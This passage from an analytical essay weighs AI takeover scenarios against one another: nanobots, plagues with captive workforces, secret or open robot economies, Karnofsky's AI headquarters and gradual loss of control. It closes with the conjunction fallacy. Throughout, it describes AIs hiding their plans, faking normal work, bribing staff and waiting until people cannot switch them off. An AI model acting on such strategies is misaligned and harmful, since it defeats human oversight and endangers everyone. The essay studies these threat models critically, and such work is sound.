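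In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed the carbon pair on silicon with a germanium-based tool. They began with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to expose two reactive sites. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from the tool, switched off the voltage and brought the tool and silicon together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, checking for a change after each step. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the silicon, and its loose end bent over and bonded to the second site.

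This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team laid out nine pairs in the shape of an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. The hardest step in their longest sequence, finishing a second chain beside the first, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

The task closely resembles the one Mann and his colleagues simulated in 2004, but on silicon instead of diamond. It also shows that calculation is a poor guide to which of two outcomes will occur when they are close in energy. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the tool's bond to the carbon would take 5.200 eV and breaking the surface's bond to it would take 5.139 eV. By those numbers, the carbon should have left with the tool slightly more often than not, but in the laboratory it nearly always stayed on the surface.

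Calculation was a better guide in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the same tool on bare silicon. It left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it tore a silicon atom out of the surface. They reasoned that replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon would strengthen its grip and make it remove silicon more reliably. The redesigned tool, which also had shorter legs, removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

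Biostasis concludes that, in these limited systems, the "fingers" problems Smalley raised were design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions. That seems fair if the results hold up. They come from one company's preprints, and the co-authors include Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for this technology for decades. Independent groups still need to repeat the work.

These experiments are also very far from building a machine. The carbon placements took place in an extreme vacuum at 4 kelvin, about −269°C, and each one used up a tool. The longest sequence has four steps and adds only eight atoms. If the success rates for those steps are independent, the whole sequence would work about 70% of the time. Even at 97% per step, the best rate Cowie and colleagues reported, a run of 100 steps would finish without an error only about 5% of the time. The replicator that Freitas imagined in 2000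 had about 70 million atoms. If it were all carbon, building it at two atoms per placement would take about 35 million placements.

Those odds would improve if the machine could find and fix its mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a small start by spotting a stray silicon atom on the surface and removing it. They would still need reusable tools, many more kinds of reaction and a way to work on many sites at once.

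Part of Moriarty's evidence is therefore out of date. One laboratory can now routinely place pairs of atoms, and its four-atom chains are a first step towards building upwards from a surface. Titotal's 60 years was a guess about the pace in 2023, and the pace has since picked up, at least in public. He also suggested that the nanofactory researchers might have benefited from studying silicon as well as carbon, which now looks right. But nobody has yet done with diamond what this team did with silicon, so the new results support the case for mechanosynthesis in general more than the case for diamondoid machines.

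### Are living things weak?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to go beyond biology partly because he thinks biology uses weak materials. In talks and comments over more than fifteen years, he has said that folded proteins are held together by "static cling", meaning van der Waals forces, the faint attractions between neighbouring atoms. Covalent bonds are roughly a hundred or more times stronger.

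Titotal objected that this leaves out other bonds as well as the covalent ones along the chain. Hydrogen bonds, which are usually stronger than van der Waals forces, do much to hold the protein in its folded shape. Some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the chain, and keratin, the protein in horn and hair, has many of them.

Yudkowsky replied that a material fails at its weakest point, so a structure of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. He said the phrase was meant for the many people who assume that living things have to be soft in order to heal and reproduce, and he wanted to give them a physical reason why something could do what a cell does and still be hard. He argued that evolution hasn't made such things because it works by small changes that must each be beneficial, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once. He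 conceded that one version of his claim, that biology "sticks to" weaker kinds of bond, was badly worded, and promised to stop using it.

The weakest-link argument is right that a few strong bonds don't make a strong object, but it fails if it depends on each weak bond being a separate weak joint. An organic chemist who reviewed titotal's criticism pointed out that many weak bonds acting together can hold better than one covalent bond. If you tried to pull a single strand out of a collagen fibre, a long enough strand would snap before it slid free.

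In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth objected more broadly that bond strength is a poor guide to the strength of a material you can hold, which depends heavily on its cracks and internal structure. Thin diamond films fail at stresses that carbon fibre can withstand, and large diamonds are not necessarily stronger under tension than good wood of the same weight. A commenter replied that this matters less for nanotechnology, because a builder who controlled the fine structure could get close to the theoretical limit set by bond strength. Another asked why strength mattered so much, since a solar-powered machine that had consumed a forest could lie flat on the ground and would not need a diamond trunk.

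Bhauth's point about making diamond is more damaging to the scenario. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that making diamond with enzymes would be physically difficult, and suggested that evolution might never have hit on the right few mutations together. Bhauth replied that adding carbon to diamond requires very reactive intermediate molecules, which enzymes can't stabilise. Cells routinely join carbon atoms, but they rely on nearby chemical groups that help the reaction and often on a temporary double bond. An atom in a diamond surface already has bonds to three neighbouring carbons, which rules out the usual ways of attaching a fourth. A commenter who had suggested some possible routes later agreed that it would be very hard.

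If bhauth is right, proteins could not grow the diamondoid machines directly. They would first have to build something that handles reactive molecules in a dry, protected space, much as CBN's vacuum chamber does. Titotal also doubted this step, arguing that a protein-based robot would hold a tool tip less steadily than the computer-controlled microscopes that already have trouble with the job.

Biostasis points out that a machine can work outside the conditions it was made in, since factories make computer chips in clean rooms and vacuum chambers and people use them anywhere. That is a good answer for factory-made medical robots, but it doesn't help much with diamondoid bacteria, which have to copy themselves in the open air. Each one would need its own sealed workshop with tools, and would have to build another workshop inside each copy.

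This weakens the case for the route in *AGI Ruin*, from proteins to diamondoid, but it doesn't rule out dangerous machines based on proteins or some other material.

### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought titotal had missed the main question. He accepted that ordinary human research probably wouldn't deliver nanofactories within our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could manage it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over. The two men gave these estimates in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*:

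| Claim | Kokotajlo | Titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Something self-copying and better than existing life is possible in some material | 95%, for a general-purpose factory dramatically better than life | above 95%, for anything better than bacteria and viruses |
| Someone will actually build a very powerful nanofactory-like thing | about 50% | no figure |
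| It will be diamondoid | about 5% | no figure |

Kokotajlo and titotal disagree strongly about whether diamondoid factories are possible, but this has little effect on what they expect to happen. Kokotajlo gives diamondoid itself only about a 5% chance, because he thinks an adequate material would take far less research than the best one. According to titotal, a long chain of difficult steps fails if any one of them is unworkable, and the simulations had already revealed problems that might make a step unworkable, such as the tips fusing.

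The agreement in the second row is weaker than it looks, because Kokotajlo means a programmable factory that far surpasses life, while Titotal means anything that improves on a bacterium. Titotal says he has no idea how large that improvement could be. Another commenter observed that diamondoid's main advantage was supposed to be its stiffness, which would let a machine place each atom precisely. A softer machine would work more like a cell, with drifting parts, steps that sometimes fail and a repair system. Broadening the claim from "diamondoid" to "any material" makes it more probable, but may give up much of what made the technology seem so powerful.

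Kokotajlo reached his 50% by first imagining far more resources than anyone would need. He argued that a galaxy-spanning empire of superintelligences could surely build a nanofactory in a million years if one were possible at all, and titotal agreed. Kokotajlo then asked whether a smaller effort would still succeed, such as one limited to a solar system, a planet, or a million superintelligences working for a few years. Since we don't know how much research the problem needs, he argued, our estimates should spread over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could do many powers of ten more research than humanity has done so far, so he thought there was a fair chance they would do enough. He admitted that the 50% was a wild guess and said titotal's numbers looked like guesses too.

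Titotal replied that the galaxy scenario has little bearing on the actual case, in which the AI has limited equipment and may have to hide. He expected the need for experiments to slow it down. If it used human laboratories, it would work at a human pace. To do without people, it would have to build a specialised automated laboratory, which would itself require people and probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought people could do the AI's physical work without slowing it much, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation could build the laboratory in a year or two. He added that they wouldn't have to work in secret. Titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that nobody in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. He also asked why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they could control people's minds.

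Kokotajlo and titotal disagree mainly about how far ideas can replace experiments and how fast the remaining experiments can go. Both expect a superintelligence to have plenty of ideas. Kokotajlo was unsure whether laboratory data or computing power for simulations would limit progress, whereas titotal was fairly confident that experiments would.

### Ideas, experiments and hands

Simulation can replace an experiment only if it is accurate enough to tell the possible outcomes apart. The most trusted standard method in quantum chemistry takes time that grows with roughly the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about 128 times as long. Faster methods grow with about the third power, so the same doubling makes them take about eight times as long, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide a reaction. The two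 bonds in CBN's experiment differed in energy by about 0.06 eV.

A man who runs a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online debate that no amount of intelligence could replace years of laboratory work. AlphaFold could learn from a large public archive of measured protein structures, but no such archive exists for diamondoid machines. His opponents replied that decades of human failure don't prove that no shortcut exists. A superintelligence might notice regularities that humans have missed, or restrict itself to designs whose behavior is easy to predict. It could also email a laboratory to request the few measurements it most needed.

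Recent results partly support each side. CBN's redesigned tool shows that a good idea can save a lot of trial and error, but the researchers had the idea after watching the first tool fail. AI has made design much faster in biology, where data are plentiful. Programs can now generate designs for proteins unlike any in nature, and in 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to write complete genomes for small viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked without revision. That would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but the researchers still had to test the designs to find out which ones worked.

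Testing is getting faster too. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it planned tens of thousands of small reactions and found a cheaper way to make a protein. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that experiments need not go at a human pace, although the equipment already existed and was built to handle liquids. An AI attempting mechanosynthesis would need microscopes that operate in a vacuum at very low temperatures, and far more of them than exist now.

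Until robots can do all of this, the plan needs people to do the physical work, as in Yudkowsky's example, where a bribed or deceived person combines what arrives in the post. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested how much AI helps with such work in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About one in twenty people in each group completed the core series, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The participants with AI seemed to get somewhat further on the individual tasks, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit.

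The result suggests that good written advice is a poor substitute for lab practice, at least for beginners. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI is far more capable than any 2025 model and could hire a trained technician instead of a novice. A technician would know how to handle the materials but would also be more likely to question their purpose.

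## Why nanobots and not a plague or a nuclear war?

An engineered plague or a nuclear war would need far less new technology than nanobots, so either seems a simpler example of what an AI could do. Yudkowsky has considered the plague and rejected it, mainly because people keep the AI's hardware running, which is the problem that AI Impacts raised. Under this infrastructure requirement, the AI would have to be able to replace people before killing them.

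### What a plague leaves undone

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in an online discussion about the strength of biological materials. A commenter told him that his talk of hard materials was confusing people and putting them off, and suggested a less exotic example, an AI that produces ten pandemics a month. Yudkowsky replied that pandemics could not replace nanotechnology in his argument. He wrote that a superintelligence "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it makes sense to kill "the humans currently keeping its computers turned on".

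His own example in that reply was algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight. If an AI could take over and repurpose algae, the algae might build enough computing hardware to keep it running after people had died. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanobots kill people, and then they or something like them do the work that people used to do, whereas a plague would only kill people.

He also worried that a plague might make audiences think of film plots, in which humans defeat the disease and then hunt down the AI's "hidden cave of shoggoths". (Shoggoths are monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a nickname for large AI models.) He wanted audiences to understand that the example was a lower bound, and that in real life "you just fall over dead".

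This second worry is less convincing. People can resist a plague by isolating themselves, developing treatments and watching for new outbreaks, so an audience that starts planning a defence hasn't necessarily misunderstood the example. Another participant, who had tried a version of the plague story on a few people, thought that more listeners were put off by nanotechnology than were misled by film plots.

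### Captive workers, willing allies and robots

Several participants tried to repair the plague example by adding a way for the AI to keep operating afterward. One suggested that the AI could control a medicine that held the disease off without curing it, and give the medicine only to a small workforce chosen for being unlikely to cause trouble. Those people would maintain its hardware and start building a new industrial base while everyone else died.

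This needs no new kind of machine, but the workforce would have a hard job. A small group could probably keep a data centre running on an existing stock of chips for a while, but making new chips is much harder and at present takes a supply chain spread over many countries. The AI would have to replace its workers or its chips before the stock wore out. It would also depend on people who had strong reasons to sabotage it.

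The commenter who proposed the ten pandemics listed other ways to preserve the infrastructure. The AI could offer weapons and advice to people willing to help it kill the rest. It could persuade people to build data centres and power supplies that nearly run themselves, or wait for people to do so for their own reasons. It could wait until general-purpose robots were common and then hack them. Or it could leave many backup copies of itself and arrange for something to restart them later, though the commenter admitted this idea was less solid.

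Another participant offered a simpler version, in which pandemics kill the people, then ordinary robots keep the AI going under a controller somewhat smarter than today's. Yudkowsky called this false. He wrote that existing robots under a moderately smart intelligence could not rebuild after the world economy collapsed, although "one well-directed algae cell could".

The participant answered that an AI would not need to rebuild the world economy, because much of it exists to feed, house, heal, transport and entertain people. The AI would only have to keep enough computers running until it had machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves, and it might shut most of itself down in the meantime. But the participant admitted not knowing how quickly the hardware would wear out, how much power it would need, how many suitable chips exist, or how hard it would be to keep power stations and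 grids working. Who is right depends largely on those quantities, and nobody in the exchange supplied them.

Yudkowsky then narrowed his claim, saying he did expect that a superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately smart system, could use existing robots to rebuild after an attack. The participant concluded that the two agreed, and added that an AI might therefore attack long before it could build nanotechnology.

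That concession weakens the original objection to plagues. If a superintelligence could use a plague and then rebuild the infrastructure it needs with existing robots, Yudkowsky's argument does not strictly depend on nanotechnology. He could still prefer nanotechnology because it would be faster and leave less to chance. But his claim about robots, like his claim about nanotechnology, is only a judgement about what a superintelligence could do. Someone who doubts that it could turn proteins into a nanofactory may equally doubt that it could turn today's robots into an economy.

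### Building the machines in secret

The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists other advantages nanotechnology would give an AI. Microscopic machines could stay hidden until the final strike, kill everybody at once and work without human help. The AI could have them within weeks. They might also make far better computers, putting the first AI to build them well ahead of its rivals. An AI that built ordinary robots would have a large, visible project that people could attack before it was ready. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or switch off.

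Many people find superintelligence and nanotechnology improbable, and the combination even more so. The author therefore imagines a world in which nanotechnology doesn't work and extreme superintelligence is impossible. An AI could still kill everyone there in three steps. First, it takes power in one country, perhaps by advising a puppet who wins an election. Next, it uses robots to build more robots, underground where possible. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

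The middle step looks weakest. The robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and other governments would have to miss it or leave it alone. The author expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and guesses that the work might take about a year. In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, superintelligences build openly with trillions of dollars of investment, and a self-sufficient robot economy still takes about a year to double. Such an economy would need between six and seven doublings to grow from 1% of the world economy to 100%. A less capable AI working in secret would probably take longer. The author concedes that hiding the project could be difficult, and that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries.

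Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also makes an argument that doesn't assume superintelligence. His argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) relies on the number of AIs. He supposes that somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that the system arrives around 2036.

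That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might quickly reach billions. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of that size on another planet, all highly skilled and trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry, even if none of them were cleverer than we are.

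Karnofsky argues that to keep people from unplugging their servers, the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories. They might get people to rent it for them through persuasion, payment or threats. They might also stay on a company's servers and fake signs of normal work. From such a base they could recruit more allies, develop weapons and make robots. Even if people found the base, they might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

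He gives no timetable for the takeover but compares it to a revolution. The AIs mostly behave while their numbers grow, and fight only when they have a real chance of winning. Humans might see some warning signs but have little time before the fighting starts.

The argument should reach people who find superintelligence hard to believe, but it depends heavily on the AIs' loyalty to one another. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. He dismisses the idea that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check, because he thinks only the total strength of AIs against humans matters. That comparison would no longer hold if a large share of the copies sided with humans. Several hundred million AIs working remotely also could not replace an electrical transformer. Karnofsky has human allies and robots do the physical work,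 so in his account too, the AIs cannot safely do without humans until somebody has built a great many machines.

### Letting people build the machines

An AI has less to hide if people want the robots. In *AI 2027*'s more pessimistic ending, an American company called OpenBrain has a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5, by the end of 2027. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup then, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits and makes itself useful.

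The robots result from an arms race. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each warn their own government about the other side's new weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits their misaligned goals. By 2030 Consensus-1's factories need land that people occupy, so it releases biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

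The attack follows the pattern Bostrom described in 2014, a coordinated strike from a hidden worldwide stockpile. Germs replace nanobots as the weapon, and a robot economy replaces them as the infrastructure. The robots come before the attack by design, and in the shorter version of AI 2027, too, the AI releases its weapon only when it has enough of them.

In the story, humans lose control long before they die. December 2027 is probably the last month in which they have any plausible chance of deciding their own future, about two and a half years before the attack. During those years they see cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and each month without an attack makes them trust the AI more. The story doesn't require magical powers of persuasion. Its authors say it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

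The speed of the robot build-up is harder to judge. *AI 2027* notes that the human economy takes about twenty years to double, while a car factory takes less than a year to produce about its own weight in cars. Plants and insects can double in weeks. But a car factory buys its steel, electronics and electricity, and a robot economy would have to make all of those too. *AI 2027* acknowledges that these growth rates are very hard to predict. If the true doubling time were five years, the AI would have to keep up its pretence for much longer.

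In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the attack itself, calling the biological route "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. One side gets extraordinary new technology in the story, and he wants to see what happens when the defenders have it too. His objection to a plague is strong if people still control capable AIs of their own. By 2030 in the story they don't, because Consensus-1 has replaced the leading systems in both countries and has no rival. His objection therefore applies most to the earlier years, when people would have to hand over their defences before anyone could use a weapon against them.

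A takeover may not need an attack. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the usual picture of one powerful AI that surprises its makers. He expects AI first to make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. An automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company might raise profits by manipulating its customers. People would find it harder and harder to steer the results, while many of them got richer.

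Training might also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. Eventually, according to *What failure looks like*, society would depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Or, without any obvious catastrophe, military leaders might one day find that nobody carried out their orders.

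The infrastructure requirement poses little difficulty for this account, because people have already put AIs in charge of much of the economy, the police and the army. Christiano also doesn't claim that everyone dies, so the AIs could keep using human labour wherever they needed it. The decline takes years, although the last stage could be sudden. His account requires AI to progress slowly enough for people to deploy it widely. He writes that if progress were fast, his expectations would look more like the picture he rejects.

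*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five stories for people who ask "but how?". It sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends to kill: no one, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI.

In the story where nobody intends the outcome, people befriend their household robots and some countries give robots legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do almost all the work. They outnumber human voters. Solar panels are more profitable than farms, so food becomes scarce. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. The robots meet the infrastructure requirement without planning to, because by then most of the economy consists of machines serving other machines.

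In the story where an AI does intend it, a system that makes social media posts realizes that people might switch it off, or might die out and stop supplying its electricity. It bribes an employee of another company to steal a more general AI, and the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of humanity sides with them in a global war, and their side wins. The survivors live pleasant lives under AI rule while the AIs quietly build a robot economy that doesn't need people. The AIs begin to use living things, including humans, as fuel and building material only after that economy is built.

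Critch and Tsimerman set these events close to the present, with humanoid robots becoming common from 2027. A slower timetable would not change the order of events, but it would give people longer to object. The chance that people will object is the main difficulty with all the accounts in which people build the machines themselves. These accounts avoid the chemistry of nanobots but require voters, soldiers and governments to give up a great deal of control without taking it back in time. There is more historical evidence about how people behave than about how a nanofactory would, though none of it concerns people with superintelligent advisers.

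### Killers who don't need to survive

In the remaining stories in the taxonomy, humans are the ones who intend to kill. In the first, countries automate their industries until they hardly need one another, then program drone fleets to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a fixed line. Each reaction triggers another, and the machines keep fighting as the people who deployed them die. In the second, robotics companies with their own mines and factories go to war with governments. One company vaccinates its staff and then releases biological weapons, hoping to bargain, but the bargaining fails. In the third, people who want humanity to end rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed its flaws.

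Human extremists need no plan for running power stations after an attack, because neither they nor their AI assistants have to survive it. A plague is therefore a much more natural weapon for them than for an AI with long-term plans. But their rehearsals of the attack would be only as good as the simulation, and a model of the entire world could easily miss problems that would arise in the real one.

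Concerns about human users also dominate much of the public discussion. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reported that many AI researchers think the nuclear danger comes from people, nations or groups using AI to destroy their enemies, rather than from AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. It also reported a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing billions of dollars in damage. An AI that did this would have access to a great many computers but would still rely on people to power them.

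### Could known weapons kill everyone?

A weapon meant to end humanity has to reach the last few thousand people, whoever launches it. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied this problem in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

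Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill us all, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) calls the exercise a war game, but by Vermeer's account it was an analysis of how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

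Nuclear war failed the test because the team thought that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND also thought that strict safeguards meant AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if militaries brought AI into the chain of decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access.

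Vermeer's team did judge pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. According to the Los Angeles Times, humans were still in charge of the attack in the report's pathogen scenario, rather than an AI acting alone.

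People could survive ordinary climate change by moving to cooler places, even as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange production on that scale while evading international monitoring.

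Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to succeed by any of these routes:

- It must have extinction as an objective.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It must persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
- It must be able to carry on without humans.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail to cause extinction. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally, so he ended up less sceptical than he began. He says extinction would be very hard to achieve but is not absurd to consider.

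The fourth item repeats the infrastructure requirement, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that dies along with its victims has gained nothing. Vermeer argues that it would also fail to kill everyone, because society would collapse before the last people were dead and someone would still have to hunt down the survivors.

The study is more about extinction than takeover. An AI could take permanent control and leave people alive, but the team deliberately excluded outcomes with survivors. One online critic added that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. That seems right, and it means the isolated communities offer much less protection. In *AI 2027*, they last only until the drones arrive. But an AI in that position has already taken control by some other means, so the plague explains only what happens after the takeover.

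The team's hypothesis covered any tools an AI might have, but the team also examined only familiar dangers, not nanotechnology or anything else nobody has yet built. Vermeer's claim that none of his scenarios could happen by accident likewise applies only to the ones he studied. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, by contrast, most people die because nobody with power stops a profitable change in land use.

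### The price of a more believable weapon

Yudkowsky wanted nanobots to illustrate an AI that depends on nobody and wins before anyone can respond. None of the substitutes illustrates both.

| Substitute for nanobots | What is easier to believe | What the argument loses |
|---|---|---|
| A plague with a captive human workforce | Needs no new kind of machine | The AI still depends on people, and on chips it may be unable to replace |
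| A secret robot economy in one country | Needs neither nanotechnology nor extreme superintelligence | Secrecy is doubtful, and the build-up probably takes years |
| Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs | Each AI only has to match a skilled remote worker | The AIs must cooperate and find allies, property and robots |
| A gradual loss of control | Resembles failures in companies and governments today | Takes years and may not kill anybody |
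| An open robot economy, then a plague | People build the machines willingly | Needs years of misplaced trust |
| Nuclear war alone | The weapons already exist | Some people would probably survive, and the AI would lose much of its infrastructure |

The slower accounts give people time to notice and respond. But Karnofsky, Christiano and *AI 2027* all expect us to waste much of it, because the AIs would be profitable and mostly well behaved. How much the extra time helps therefore depends on whether people could recognise the danger while still benefiting from the AIs.

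In another online discussion, a commenter argued that the measures likely to prevent Yudkowsky's sudden takeover hardly overlap with those likely to prevent Christiano's slow one. If an AI could build its own infrastructure in weeks, people would have to stop it before it started. But if it needed years of human help, governments could still change the rules during that time, unless the AIs had already persuaded them not to.

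## Does adding detail make the claim less probable?

Every takeover story, from diamondoid bacteria to the robot economy of *AI 2027*, is a specific version of the general claim that a misaligned superintelligence would find some way to win. If the nanobot story comes true, so does the general claim, which could also come true in other ways. The nanobot story therefore can't be more probable than the general claim.

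This follows from the conjunction rule, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called perhaps the simplest law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"A and B" can't be more probable than "A", whether or not A and B are related. Adding a detail that is almost certain to accompany A lowers the probability very little, while adding a doubtful one lowers it a lot. People are easily led to judge "A and B" more probable than "A", a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

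### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The undergraduates were then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

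Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match while lowering the probability. When they dropped the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. Given a longer list of statements to rank, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science still ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", despite their training.

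Another of their experiments is closer to the AI case because it concerned forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The forecasters gave the more detailed story more than three times the probability of the simpler one, with average estimates (geometric means) of 0.47% and 0.14%.

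A suspension of relations seems to have no cause when it is described alone, and the invasion supplies one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both together. The claim "AI kills everyone" also lacks a stated cause, and adding a nanofactory supplies one.

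### Did people misread the question?

People who see "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" could take the first statement to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to prevent that reading. They asked 119 other people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% rated the longer one higher. When they asked people which statement they would bet on, 56% chose the longer one. The wording evidently affected the answers, but most people still made the error in each version.

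Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, raised a different objection, that "probability" in everyday use can mean something like plausibility or credibility. The description of Linda is irrelevant to a purely mathematical answer, but people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. So they may sensibly think they are being asked which statement makes the more believable story.

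Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. The students then had to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical explanation. The sample was small, and because the students explained the word only after answering, some may have been describing how they reached their answer rather than how they read the question.

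Both sides agree that people do better with counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When respondents were asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Tversky and Kahneman think counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it leaves less room for non-mathematical meanings. A later preregistered replication with 1,032 participants again found the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem and did not support ambiguity as the explanation. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) pooled results from 3,276 participants and found that paying people for correct answers helps slightly.

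The objection about "probability" is weaker against the Poland result, because the participants were professional forecasters who chose among numerical percentages. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* also points out that the group given the shorter statement could not have read it as "suspension but no invasion", because that group never saw any mention of an invasion.

But using separate groups also creates a problem. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's essays suggested that the mention of Poland may have given the second group a useful idea. If the first group had never thought of an invasion, and it was a fairly likely route to a suspension, the second group had good reason to give a higher number. A second commenter replied that the forecasters had still made a mistake, though a less embarrassing one, because either the first group's figure was too low or the second group's was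 too high.

Someone who has never thought of any way a program could hurt people can learn something from a named mechanism, and may reasonably come to think takeover more likely. Their estimate for takeover in general should then rise too, so that it stays at least as high as their estimate for takeover by that mechanism.

### Yudkowsky's warning to futurists

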